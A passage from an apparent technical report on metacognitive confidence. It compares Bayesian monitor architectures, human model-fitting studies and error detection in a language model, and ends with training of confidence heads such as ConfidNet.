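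The monitor therefore uses the answer as evidence about the photograph and gives it a weight that depends on ρ. If X_conf is zero, the monitor's own evidence is neutral, and its confidence in "wolf" is 0.84, the decider's overall accuracy, when ρ = 0 and 0.69 when ρ = 0.6. Confidence approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1, because the answer then adds almost nothing to the information in X_conf.

The calculation requires the monitor to estimate σ_act, σ_conf and ρ. If the true correlation is 0.6 but the monitor assumes independence, it outputs 0.84 instead of the correct 0.69. Fleming and Daw show by simulation that mistaken beliefs about any of the three quantities can produce systematic overconfidence or underconfidence, even though the evidence is unchanged.

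### How the simpler models fit inside the second-order model

Given X_conf = y and a supposed w, the average value of X_act is

w(1 − r) + ry, where r = ρσ_act/σ_conf.

When r = 1, w disappears from this expression. Once X_conf is known, the answer is then equally likely whether the animal is a wolf or a dog, so its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and the monitor can ignore the answer.

The first-order model is the case with ρ = 1 and σ_conf = σ_act. In the post-decisional model, X_conf has a mean of 2w, but halving it gives it a mean of w without losing information. The halved variable has a standard deviation of σ_act/√2 and a correlation with X_act of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so r is 1, as in the first-order model. In both models, X_conf contains all the information in X_act about whether the photograph shows a wolf.

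This stops being true once any information is lost between the decision and the confidence rating. Fleming and Daw give the example of someone who judges a stimulus and then forgets part of the evidence. The person's answer is then a clue to what they forgot, and a rational monitor should take it into account. They argue that most real systems probably lose information too, since even passing a signal between brain areas can add noise.

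### Hierarchical and parallel monitors

In a hierarchical architecture, the monitor gets a degraded copy of the decision variable, for example

X_conf = X_act + noise.

If σ_act = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75, then σ_conf = 1.25, ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.64. An ideal monitor of this kind uses the answer to correct for some of the noise. If the decider answers "wolf" and the copy is −0.4, the monitor can infer that the noise was negative and that X_act was probably just above zero. Its confidence never falls below 0.5, because every value of X_act that produces the answer "wolf" favours a wolf.

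In a parallel architecture, the monitor has its own evidence. In the purest case ρ = 0, so X_conf and X_act share only their dependence on the true class of the photograph. This is a recomputing monitor. Fleming and Daw treat the hierarchical and parallel architectures as settings of their model. The model resembles a hierarchical architecture when ρ is high and σ_conf is greater than σ_act, and a parallel one when ρ is low.

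In some models, the monitor does not use the answer to estimate confidence. In *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022), the monitor receives the size of the decision variable and converts it into a probability of being correct. Noise enters either when the monitor reads the decision variable or when the person reports a rating.

### Which models fit human ratings

Maniscalco and Lau (2016), in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, compared hierarchical models with two alternatives. In single-channel models, the same evidence supports the answer and the rating, with no extra noise. In dual-channel models, separate "conscious" and "unconscious" channels contribute to the answers. The data came from a masking experiment, in which a second shape made the target harder to see and people rated the target's visibility. The hierarchical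 models fit the data best after adjustment for differences in complexity. In the most successful version, the signal fades and picks up noise before the monitor receives it.

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence*, ran a much larger comparison, with 14 models and three experiments:

- In Experiment 1, 59 people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, at a single level of difficulty, over 3,500 trials each.
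- In Experiment 2, 20 people judged which way a striped patch was tilted, at three levels of contrast, over 2,800 trials each.
- In Experiment 3, 45 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, at eight levels of difficulty, over 1,600 trials each.

Many of the models differ in where they add metacognitive noise, which *Consensus Goals in the Field of Visual Metacognition* (Rahnev, Balsdon and colleagues, 2022) defines as noise that affects confidence ratings but not the primary decisions. The simplest choice is to add normally distributed noise to the monitor's copy of X_act. If the noise pushes that copy across the decision criterion, this version assigns the lowest confidence rating.

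The lognormal model puts the noise in the confidence thresholds. On each trial, a threshold's distance from the decision criterion is e^m, where m varies normally with standard deviation σ_meta. Thresholds therefore never cross the criterion, and those further away vary more, so a person's standard for "very sure" is less stable than their standard for "slightly sure". With σ_meta = 0.5, a threshold that is typically 0.5 units away lies between 0.30 and 0.82 on about two trials in three, while one typically 2 units away lies between 1.21 and 3.30.

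CASANDRE comes from Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*. Its confidence variable is

|X_act − c| / (estimated σ_act),

where c is the decision criterion. The monitor reads the distance exactly but has only a noisy estimate of how noisy the decider is. Boundy-Singer and colleagues call the uncertainty in this estimate meta-uncertainty. A person with high meta-uncertainty will sometimes treat weak evidence as if it were reliable.

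The table ranks nine of the models on each experiment by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favors a close fit and applies a two-point penalty for each adjustable parameter. Shekhar and Rahnev fitted all 14 models to the other experiments but only 12 to Experiment 1, because it had only one level of difficulty, which makes two of the models identical to simpler ones.

| Model | What confidence is based on | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
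|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard signal detection | X_act | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Gaussian noise | X_act plus normal noise | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Lognormal noise | X_act, with noisy thresholds | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| CASANDRE | X_act relative to estimated noise | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Weighted evidence and visibility | X_act, stimulus strength and noise | – | 4 | 2 |
| Positive evidence | Only evidence for the chosen answer | 11 | 12 | 1 |
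| Bayesian, single signal | Probability computed from X_act | – | 14 | 14 |
| Stochastic detection and retrieval | Separate, correlated evidence | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Second-order | Probability computed from separate, correlated evidence and the answer | 3 | 13 | 12 |

The lognormal model fit the data best in the first two experiments. In Experiment 3 the positive-evidence model fit best, although it had ranked near the bottom in the first two. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that the stimuli explain the change. The dots in Experiment 3 look disordered when they move in many directions, so people can see that a trial is hard, whereas the noisy patches in Experiment 2 gave fewer such cues. In Experiment 3, people were more confident on easier trials even when they were wrong, and few models can reproduce that pattern.

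The weighted evidence and visibility model can reproduce it, because its confidence variable combines X_act with the strength of the stimulus. In this report's terms, the model mixes a reading monitor with a difficulty monitor. Allowing for stimulus strength significantly improved the fit for 10 of the 20 people in Experiment 2 and 38 of the 45 in Experiment 3. When Shekhar and Rahnev gave this model lognormal noise, it fit Experiment 3 better than every other model, by at least 215 AIC points, and its fit to Experiment 2 was not significantly worse than that of the best model.

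They conclude that the results cast doubt on models with separate signals for the answer and the rating. The second-order model did badly in Experiments 2 and 3, but it assumes both that the monitor has separate evidence and that people rate by placing thresholds on a probability. The Bayesian model with a single signal shares only the assumption about probability, and it came last both times. The stochastic detection and retrieval model has separate evidence but places its thresholds directly on X_conf, and it came second in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, where the single level of difficulty makes the use of probabilities matter much less, the second-order model came third. The conversion to probability is therefore more likely than the separate evidence to explain the second-order model's poor results. Xue (2024) also tested the assumption about probability, by comparing 16 models, and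 found overwhelming support for confidence based on raw evidence.

The shape of the noise can also matter more than the architecture. In Experiment 1, the Gaussian and lognormal models both had a monitor that works from X_act, but the Gaussian model was more than 1,000 AIC points worse. The second-order model, which gives the monitor separate evidence, was only 219 points worse than the lognormal model. A parallel model that described the noise better might have fit considerably better. Shekhar and Rahnev also expect "metacognitive noise" to include changes in arousal, the influence of earlier trials and variation in the stimuli, and only some of these are noise in reading the decision variable.

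In the second-order model, ρ measures how closely the monitor's evidence follows the decider's, so we would want to know it to learn about access. Shekhar and Rahnev simulated ratings from the model with known settings and then fitted the model to those ratings, but they could not recover ρ reliably in any of the three experimental designs. The model has more than one source of noise, and a change in one can look much like a change in another. Even a good fit would therefore have left ρ uncertain.

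In a more recent paper, *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch fitted 11 models to 13 experiments and found that no single model was best throughout. Versions of the weighted evidence and visibility model did best for masked patterns, low-contrast patterns and moving dots. For judging which line was longer, the best model gave the monitor its own evidence, gathered in parallel with the decision. For judging which display had more dots, the decision variable alone was enough. The model behind the M-ratio was never the best.

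People may use different mechanisms for lines and for dots. But all these comparisons use only stimuli, answers and ratings, so they need assumptions about the noise to tell the architectures apart. Rahnev and colleagues, a group of 26 researchers, list detailed and falsifiable models of visual metacognition as a goal they don't expect to reach within ten years.

### A better score with less access

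Suppose a monitor receives the decider's answer and an independent sample of the same quality as the decider's own, so that σ_act = σ_conf = 1 and ρ = 0. Its confidence rises with aX_conf, the strength of its sample's evidence for that answer.

When the answer is correct, aX_conf has a mean of +1, and when the answer is wrong, it has a mean of −1. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases. The difference between the values for a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen error has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so

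AUROC2 = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.92.

A monitor that reads the decision variable perfectly scores only about 0.80, as calculated earlier from the ideal type-2 curve. The monitor with no access to the decider's internal state does much better, scoring 0.92. Both figures hold even if every trial uses the same photograph, so they don't depend on differences in difficulty. To reach 0.92, the first monitor would need a decider with a d′ of about 3.3.

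The reader uses only the decider's evidence, so it assigns high confidence to any error in which noise pushed X_act far onto the wrong side. An independent sample is unlikely to also fall far on the wrong side on the same trial.

The independent monitor's score does not depend on the decider's ability at all. If the decider were close to guessing, a perfect reader would score close to 0.5 while the independent monitor would still score 0.92. Fleming and Daw use a case of this kind to describe "blind insight", in which people perform near chance but can still tell their correct answers from their errors. (They write that it occurs as σ_act approaches zero, but this must be a slip, since a small σ_act makes the decider accurate.)

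The table compares four monitors of the same decider, whose d′ is 2. Its last column applies the criterion from the repeated-photograph example, with the stimulus and the answer held fixed.

| Monitor's evidence | AUROC2 | Does confidence still depend on X_act? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of X_act with added noise (standard deviation 0.75) | 0.70 | Yes |
| X_act exactly | 0.80 | Yes |
| Independent sample, plus the answer | 0.92 | No |
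| X_act exactly, plus an independent sample | 0.95 | Yes |

The independent monitor scores higher than two of the monitors with access and lower than the third, so we can't use the score to determine which kind of monitor we have. We can use the criterion instead, because when the classifier gives the same answer to the same photograph, the perfect reader's confidence rises with the margin, unlike the independent monitor's.

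Intermediate cases follow the same pattern. As the correlation between two equally good samples rises, AUROC2 falls from 0.92 at ρ = 0 to about 0.84 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.81 at ρ = 0.9. Fleming and Daw report this decline in their own simulations and explain that a higher correlation makes it harder for the monitor to recognise the decider's errors.

They also point out that the stochastic detection and retrieval model, in its original form as a model of memory, predicts instead that a higher ρ improves type-2 sensitivity. A small change to the wolf example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the monitor uses only the strength of its evidence, |X_conf|, and not whether that evidence agrees with the answer. At ρ = 0 its AUROC2 is 0.5, because the strength of an independent sample is unrelated to whether the decider was right. At ρ = 1 it rises to 0.80. Closer coupling therefore raises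 type-2 sensitivity when the monitor ignores the answer and lowers it when the monitor uses the answer, so even from a change in type-2 sensitivity we can't infer whether access has increased or decreased.

### What "second-order" means

Fleming and Daw introduce their model with an example of two people. One judges a stimulus, and the other, who has seen the same stimulus, rates how likely the first is to be right. Fleming and Daw propose that people evaluate their own decisions by the same kind of calculation, which they call "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor". The same equations would therefore apply to an observer with no special access to the decision.

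The phrase "inferring the state of the decider" can make this easy to miss. Unlike a difficulty monitor, a second-order monitor computes a probability for every possible value of X_act. But if ρ = 0, it computes those probabilities from the answer and its own view of the photograph, so the decider's state affects the monitor's representation of it only through the answer.

A positive ρ doesn't establish access either, because the correlation can come from the photographs. Fleming and Daw say as much about their two observers, whose samples are partly alike because they face the same variation in the stimulus. Here are two systems with exactly the same second-order description, σ_act = σ_conf = 1 and ρ = 0.6:

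- Two classifiers have no connection. Some wolves look more wolf-like than others to both of them, and this accounts for 60% of the variance in each one's evidence. The remaining 40% is private noise.
- All the photographs are equally clear, and all the noise is internal. The monitor computes X_conf as 0.6 times X_act plus 0.4 times a sample of its own, which has a mean of w and a standard deviation of 2.

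Over many photographs, the two systems produce the same distribution of answers and confidence ratings, so fitting models to those data cannot distinguish them. When the photograph stays the same, however, the correlation between the unconnected classifiers disappears, while the correlation in the other system remains 0.6.

The second-order model may be less of an outsider's view than this suggests, because Fleming and Daw explicitly allow X_conf to be a noisy reading of X_act, or the same neural activity at a later time. With high ρ and added noise, the model describes a monitor that has access to X_act but loses some of the information. If such a monitor uses the answer, that isn't evidence against its access, since an ideal reader of a noisy copy should use the answer too.

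The reply is correct, and Guggenmos uses "second-order" this way. He calls confidence a second-order process, citing Fleming and Daw, but his monitor works from the evidence that guided the decision. He also leaves out reports of having made an error, so confidence can't fall below chance, whereas in Fleming and Daw's model it can. The term therefore covers both monitors that use the decision evidence imperfectly and monitors that don't use it at all.

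The important quantity is the correlation between X_act and X_conf across repetitions of the same stimulus. In the normal model with both means equal to w, the average value of X_conf for a given X_act = x is

w + ρ(σ_conf/σ_act)(x − w),

where ρ now refers to those repetitions alone. If it is zero, confidence doesn't depend on X_act once the stimulus and the answer are fixed. If it is positive, confidence does depend on X_act. But the second-order equations are the same whether the monitor receives the decision variable or merely shares some of its noise, so choosing between these explanations requires evidence about how the system is connected, or an intervention on X_act itself.

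## Error detection and other proposed signs of second-order confidence

Researchers can rarely measure X_act, so they look for patterns in confidence ratings that only some models can produce. Fleming and Daw checked their three models for an X-pattern, confidence below chance and effects of having acted. They also used the second-order model to explain M-ratios above 1. The table shows which monitors of a two-choice decider produce each pattern, assuming the monitors calculate correctly and, for M-ratios, that all trials are equally hard. The independent observer sees the photograph and the decider's answer but not X_act.

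| Proposed sign | Reads X_act exactly | Reads X_act, then gets new evidence | Independent observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence below chance | No | Yes | Yes |
| M-ratio above 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence depends on having answered | No | No | Yes |

The independent observer produces all four patterns, so none of them establishes access. Each can still rule out some kinds of monitor, and all but the X-pattern are evidence against a monitor that only reads X_act exactly.

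### The X-pattern

As a stronger stimulus makes a task easier, confidence often rises on correct trials and falls on errors. A monitor that reads X_act exactly produces this fall without detecting any errors, so the fall doesn't by itself show that a monitor notices mistakes.

Suppose the photographs are murky, with d′ = 1. The decision variable is on average 1.01 units from the criterion after a correct answer and 0.64 after an error. With clear photographs and d′ = 3, the averages are 1.64 and 0.44. When the photograph is clear, noise rarely pushes the decision variable to the wrong side of the criterion, and when it does, the variable usually lands close to the criterion. A reader that bases its confidence on this distance will therefore be less confident, on average, in its errors on clear photographs than in its errors on murky ones.

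An independent observer that sees the photographs equally well produces an even wider X. When d′ = 1, its evidence for the decider's answer averages 0.5 after correct answers and −0.5 after errors. When d′ = 3, the averages are 1.5 and −1.5. The X-pattern is still evidence against a pure difficulty monitor, which gives correct and wrong answers the same confidence at each level of difficulty.

Fleming and Daw point out that the exact reader's X-pattern depends on which variable the experimenter plots confidence against. If we could plot it against |X_act|, confidence would rise on both correct trials and errors. In their other two models, the lines for correct and wrong answers would still diverge if plotted against the confidence variable. So the pattern could distinguish the models, but only if we could already measure the internal states.

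A missing X-pattern isn't informative either. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) shows that ideal confidence on errors also rises as trials get easier if the monitor has good evidence about each trial's difficulty. In the example, a reader that knows d′ for each photograph has average log-odds of 0.64 on errors when d′ = 1 and 1.32 when d′ = 3, which correspond to confidences of about 0.65 and 0.79. This may be why people in Shekhar and Rahnev's moving-dots experiment were more confident on easier trials even when they were wrong.

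In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025), 60 people were, as expected, more confident in correct answers on the easier task (3.66 against 3.39) and slightly less confident in wrong ones (2.68 against 2.74). All seven rules the study tested for computing confidence in neural networks produced the same pattern. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) compared GPT-4 with people on 60 questions in two-choice, four-choice and open versions. GPT-4 showed a weaker pattern that changed with the format. People also departed from the ideal pattern, because their confidence in wrong answers rose on the easiest quarter of the questions.

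### Confidence below chance

In a two-choice task, a monitor detects an error when its confidence in the answer falls below 0.5, which means it gives the other answer a higher probability. An exact reader of X_act can never detect an error this way. For the classifier with d′ = 2, a post-decisional monitor that adds one fresh sample of equal quality detects 67% of the errors, and an independent observer with one such sample detects 57%. Both wrongly flag about 3% of the correct answers.

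Error detection therefore requires evidence that did not determine the answer. Closer coupling between X_conf and X_act makes errors harder to recognise, so Fleming and Daw suggest that overly close coupling could cause the loss of insight in some psychiatric and neurological disorders. Noisier confidence evidence could have the same effect.

Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, review experiments that Patrick Rabbitt began in the 1960s, in which people reliably noticed their own mistakes in simple, fast tasks without feedback. They were worse at this when the stimulus appeared only briefly, or when the next one followed soon after the response. This suggests that they kept processing the stimulus after answering. In a later experiment by Resulaj and colleagues, people moved a handle towards one of two targets to show which way some dots were moving.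 The dots vanished when the movement began, yet people sometimes veered towards the other target, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. They were presumably using evidence that was still on its way through the visual system when they started to move.

If this late evidence combines with the evidence behind the decision, as in the post-decisional model, the monitor has access to X_act. But a separate process that evaluates the stimulus by its own route would also perform worse when the display is brief, so Rabbitt's results fit either account.

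Correcting an error is also different from knowing about it. People can correct an error within 10–20 milliseconds, even when told not to, and sometimes without realising it. Yeung and Summerfield describe a task in which people corrected all their errors but noticed only half. An early electrical brain signal, the error-related negativity, was equally strong for noticed and unnoticed errors, while a later one, the error positivity, appeared only when people noticed the error. A system can therefore act on evidence against its own answer without being able to use that evidence in a confidence report.

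The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two possible answers. With many options, a decider may choose an answer that has a 20% chance of being right because every other answer is even less likely. A first-order monitor can correctly rate the chosen answer as probably wrong. In such a task, the equivalent of confidence below 0.5 is a judgment that a specific other answer is more likely.

### M-ratios above 1

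When all trials are equally hard, an M-ratio above 1 also requires information that X_act doesn't contain. Maniscalco and Lau suggested that such ratios might come from estimation errors or unstable thresholds. Fleming and Daw reply that they routinely see ratios above 1 in experiments and that their model explains them. They simulated monitors with a correlation of 0.5 between X_conf and X_act. When X_conf was much less noisy than X_act, meta-d′ regularly exceeded d′, and these monitors also began to detect errors.

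A high M-ratio is not evidence of access. The independent observer has an M-ratio of about 1.65 when its sample is as good as the decider's, and the difficulty monitor in the earlier mixture of easy and hard trials reached 1.8 with even less information about individual decisions. Because variation in difficulty can push the ratio above 1, researchers who find such a ratio should check for that first. If difficulty did not vary, and the estimate is precise enough to exclude 1, the monitor has probably gained evidence from somewhere other than X_act.

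### Does acting change confidence?

A second-order monitor uses the decider's answer as evidence, so its confidence ratings should separate right from wrong answers better when they are made after the answer than before it. Fleming and Daw's simulations also predict that average confidence will be lower after the answer. In the first-order and post-decisional models, the answer adds no information, so an effect of answering on confidence would be evidence that the monitor has incomplete access to the decision variable.

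Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave people 20 seconds to work on an anagram, then briefly showed a word and asked whether it was the solution. Different groups rated their confidence before seeing the word, after seeing it but before deciding, or after deciding. The slope relating accuracy to confidence was 0.63 for people who had already decided, 0.40 for those who had only seen the word and 0.29 for those who hadn't seen it. Only the difference between 0.63 and 0.40 tests the prediction, and it was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.046, with 86 people across the three groups). Fleming and Daw developed their simulations before learning of these data, which makes the agreement more impressive than the p-value alone would make it.

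In *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020) had people judge whether a display contained more red or green dots. Metacognitive efficiency, measured as the difference between meta-d′ and d′, was higher when people rated their confidence after pressing a key. The effect was small in each of two experiments, with 15 and 19 people, but combining the experiments gave a Bayes factor of 19 in favour of the effect. Meta-d′ alone did not change significantly in either experiment. Electrical activity over motor and frontal areas was also more synchronised before ratings that followed a key press, and this difference disappeared when people reported a random letter instead of their confidence.

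Ratings made after an action also come later, so people have more time to process the stimulus. Wokke and colleagues argue against this explanation because d′ was no higher when the rating came last. However, some of the extra time comes after the key press, when it could improve the rating but not the answer.

In *Confidence in action*, Siedlecka, Koculak and Paulewicz (2021) compared decisions made with and without a movement. People pressed a key if they thought one side of the screen had more dots and did nothing if they chose the other side. When people reported an error, they were right 84% of the time after a key press and 56% of the time without one. Confidence also tracked accuracy better after a press. However, people reported errors on fewer than 3% of trials, and some of these could have been slips of the finger, which someone can notice without examining the evidence behind the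 decision. Accuracy was also slightly higher with a press, at 72% against 70%.

Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020) found a different result in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*. In their study, 23 people watched stripes alternate between leftward and rightward motion for five seconds and judged which direction had lasted longer. On some trials they gave their answer and then rated their confidence, and on others they only rated their confidence in a decision they did not report. On half the trials they also tracked the motion with two keys. Tracking made people slightly more confident, but the M-ratio was similar with tracking (1.06) and without it (0.98). Giving the answer had no clear effect on confidence or metacognition.

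The comparison between spoken and unspoken answers was weak because the researchers had to infer the unspoken ones from the tracking keys. When both an inferred and a real answer were available, they matched only 65.5% of the time. The experiment also removed the movement but not the decision. People who decide silently still know what they decided, so a second-order monitor could use that answer whether or not they spoke.

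A movement can affect confidence even when it carries no information about the stimulus. In *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* (Loretani, Bédé and colleagues, 2026), 24 people reported the orientation of a striped patch by clicking in a small or a large circle, and could then ask to see the patch again. They asked less often after clicking in the small circle (46% against 53%, adjusted for movement time), although circle size had no clear overall effect on accuracy. The M-ratio was 1.13 with small circles and 0.76 with large ones, but Loretani and colleagues call this difference only suggestive, and 1.13 is just one standard error above 1. The computer chose the circle's size at random, so people's willingness to rely on their answer depended partly on a feature that was unrelated to X_act and visible to any onlooker.

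Causal evidence also suggests that motor signals contribute to confidence. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment in which a magnetic pulse over the premotor cortex changed confidence without changing performance. The pulse lowered confidence in correct answers when it conflicted with the person's action and raised it when the two agreed. But motor signals could indicate to the monitor which answer the person gave without indicating how strong the evidence for it was.

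### Error detection in a language model

Kumaran and colleagues looked for second-order confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered the TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence, which produced the calibration results described earlier. In a new prompt, the researchers then showed the model each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they showed it the verdict as well and asked again for the correct answer.

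The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67. This is the type-2 d′ discussed earlier, so its size depends partly on the model's strong tendency to endorse its answers. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the model's activations at the line break just after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can depend on the question and answer but not on the later instruction to check. The table gives each signal's AUROC for predicting the verdict and for predicting whether the new answer was right when the model changed a wrong one.

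| Predicted outcome | Log-probability | Stated confidence | Best combination | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Success of the new answer | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The "best combination" uses the other available measures, including, when predicting all verdicts, whether the first answer was right. Adding stated confidence to log-probability alone raised the AUROC for predicting the verdict from 0.67 to 0.83.

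Interventions on 1,000 trials showed that the activations at the line break can affect the verdict. Replacing the answer's input with an average reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the original line-break activations in a single layer raised it to 0.89. Removing the information at the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carried the same information. In the layer with the clearest overlap, disrupting the last token gave a d′ of 0.82, and disrupting both positions gave 0.31. The main results also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

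Kumaran and colleagues conclude that these models have a second-order architecture. They argue that a first-order system cannot classify its own answer as wrong, because the signal that selected the answer is by definition highest for that answer. This would be true of a two-choice task. But TriviaQA questions are open-ended, so the most probable answer may still be more likely wrong than right, and a first-order monitor could reject it.

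Their stronger evidence is that stated confidence predicts the verdict better than average log-probability does. But average log-probability is only one measure of the process that generated the answer, and it depends on wording as well as content. If a model puts most of its probability on one author but splits it between "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", each name will have a low log-probability. The average also leaves out how close the runner-up was and most of what happened in earlier layers. Confidence based on more of the generating process would contain information that the average lacks, and so would confidence from an independent evaluation. The result therefore rules out a monitor that uses only this average, but not first-order confidence in general.

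The activations predict successful corrections only modestly. The combination's score of 0.48 is about chance, so the activations improve on chance by about 0.11. The effect was larger in a task about whether one statement follows from another, with an AUROC of 0.86. Even there, whether a second attempt will succeed depends largely on what the model knows about the question, and an evaluation of the question could reveal that without any information about how the first answer arose.

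Kumaran and colleagues take the improved second answers as further evidence of a separate evaluation, because the model always chose its most probable token and so couldn't have improved by random resampling. But extra computation could explain the improvement, since the instructions for the first answer forbade reasoning and the second answers often contained it.

They also tested whether the activations reflected only how well the model knew each topic. They sampled 20 answers to every question and used the share that were correct as a measure of knowledge. The activations still improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer and whether the second answer would be right, which is good evidence against a monitor that tracks only difficulty. Their argument that the verdict and knowledge signals are independent is weaker. It rests on the two probe directions being almost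 at right angles, with a cosine of 0.007, but directions that are far from parallel can evidently carry much the same information. A probe trained on the statement task predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.93, although its direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the trivia probe's.

The checking stage could not have shown direct access to the original decision, because the new prompt contains only the text of the question and the answer. The model has to compute everything else again, as a recomputing monitor would, although it uses the same network that produced the answer. The model gave its stated confidence in the same response as the answer, however, so that confidence could have drawn on internal states from the answer's generation. Since the stated confidence predicts the verdict that the model later reached from the text alone, the two probably share an evaluation of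 how well the answer fits the question. It is unclear whether the stated confidence also contains information available only during generation.

The model could also detect errors in answers it had not generated. For 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote three kinds of wrong answer, or foils: plausible, clearly wrong and unrelated to the question. Each one appeared in the prompt as "the candidate's answer".

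| Source of the answer | d′ | Wrong answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 1.78 | 59% |
| Plausible foil | 2.57 | 31% |
| Clearly wrong foil | 3.07 | 11% |
| Unrelated foil | 5.08 | 2% |

For the foils, Gemma had no earlier decision process of its own to read, so this kind of error detection does not require reading one, and evaluating the question and the proposed answer is enough.

The higher scores for foils don't show that Gemma lacks access to its own decisions, because even the plausible foils were probably easier to reject. Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly, so it could often compare the foil with an answer it knew. When it rejected a foil and gave another answer, the new answer was right 83–89% of the time. Its own errors come only from questions it got wrong, and each was the answer it had rated most probable. Any monitor with the same knowledge would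 tend to accept those errors. Changing the label from "your answer" to "the candidate's answer" could also have made the model more likely to say no. A fairer test would use another system's wrong answers to the questions Gemma got wrong, choose those that Gemma rates about as probable as its own errors, and give both the same label.

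## What trained confidence heads take as input

Psychologists have to infer what information a person's monitor uses, whereas engineers choose a confidence head's input and can trace every connection. Engineers can therefore examine those connections to answer some questions about what information the head can access that confidence ratings could not answer. How the head uses its input depends on training.

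### What the training rewards

To train a confidence head, an engineer usually trains the classifier first, fixes its weights, and then runs it on labelled photographs. For each photograph, the engineer records the activations h of some layer, usually a late one, and a target Y, which is 1 if the classifier's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The head turns h into a number g(h) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the head's weights to reduce an average loss, such as the squared error (g(h) − Y)² or the cross-entropy −Y ln g(h) − (1 − Y) ln(1 − g(h)).

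Both losses have the same optimum:

g*(h) = P(Y = 1 | h).

Any feature in h that predicts correctness lowers the loss, whether that feature describes the classifier's decision or only the photograph. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for heads that read a language model's reasoning step by step.

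Take the earlier mixture of clear photographs (d′ = 3) and murky ones (d′ = 1), and suppose h contains both the decision variable's distance from the criterion and a measure of clarity. The lowest squared error the head can reach depends on which of these it uses:

| Information used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.152 |
| Clarity | 0.138 |
| Distance from the criterion | 0.130 |
| Both | 0.124 |

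Clarity alone gives roughly half of the possible improvement. If clarity is easier to extract from h than the distance is, training may produce something close to a difficulty monitor, and the engineer can't detect this by watching the loss fall.

A different training target could make input features less useful. Demin and colleagues suggest that if a network's errors come from internal noise, engineers could average its noisy representations over time and use the average as the ground truth. The head would then have to judge how far the current representation is from the average for that stimulus. Stimulus features could predict the typical size of this error, but not its size on a given occasion.

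### ConfidNet and its copied encoder

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, which is trained to predict another target, the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If a classifier gives "wolf" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, its top-class probability is 0.9 whatever the animal is, but its true-class probability is 0.9 for a wolf and 0.1 for a dog. With K classes, the classifier's answer is always right when the true-class probability is above 1/2 and always wrong when it is below 1/K.

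Nobody knows the true class of a new photograph, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from activations. It minimises squared error, so its best output is

Σ_k P(true class is k | h) × p_k(h),

where p_k is the classifier's probability for class k. Suppose the classifier gives "wolf" 0.9, but only 70% of photographs with these activations show wolves. The best output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The 0.9 is a fact about the classifier, while the 0.7 is a fresh assessment of what the photograph shows. This target therefore rewards a mixture of reading and recomputing, even when all the information comes from the classifier. The result also differs from the probability that the answer is right, which is 0.70.

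ConfidNet consists of five dense layers attached to the classifier's second-to-last layer. Corbière and colleagues tested it on five image datasets, and it had a higher AUROC than the top-class probability on all of them. The gains were mostly small, for example from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects. They were larger for the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors, which rose from 45.4% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10. Training with a correct-or-incorrect label instead of the graded target gave 48.0%. The researchers think the graded target helps because an accurate classifier makes few errors to learn from.

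In a further training stage, they adapted the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Changing the classifier's encoder would have changed the classifier's answers, so they trained a separate copy for the confidence network. They lowered the learning rate and switched off dropout to keep the copy close to the original. The table shows the precision-recall measure for the two datasets on which they compared the stages.

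| Source of confidence | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-100 (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 35.1% | 72.0% |
| ConfidNet on the classifier's activations | 43.9% | 72.7% |
| ConfidNet with its own encoder | 45.9% | 73.7% |

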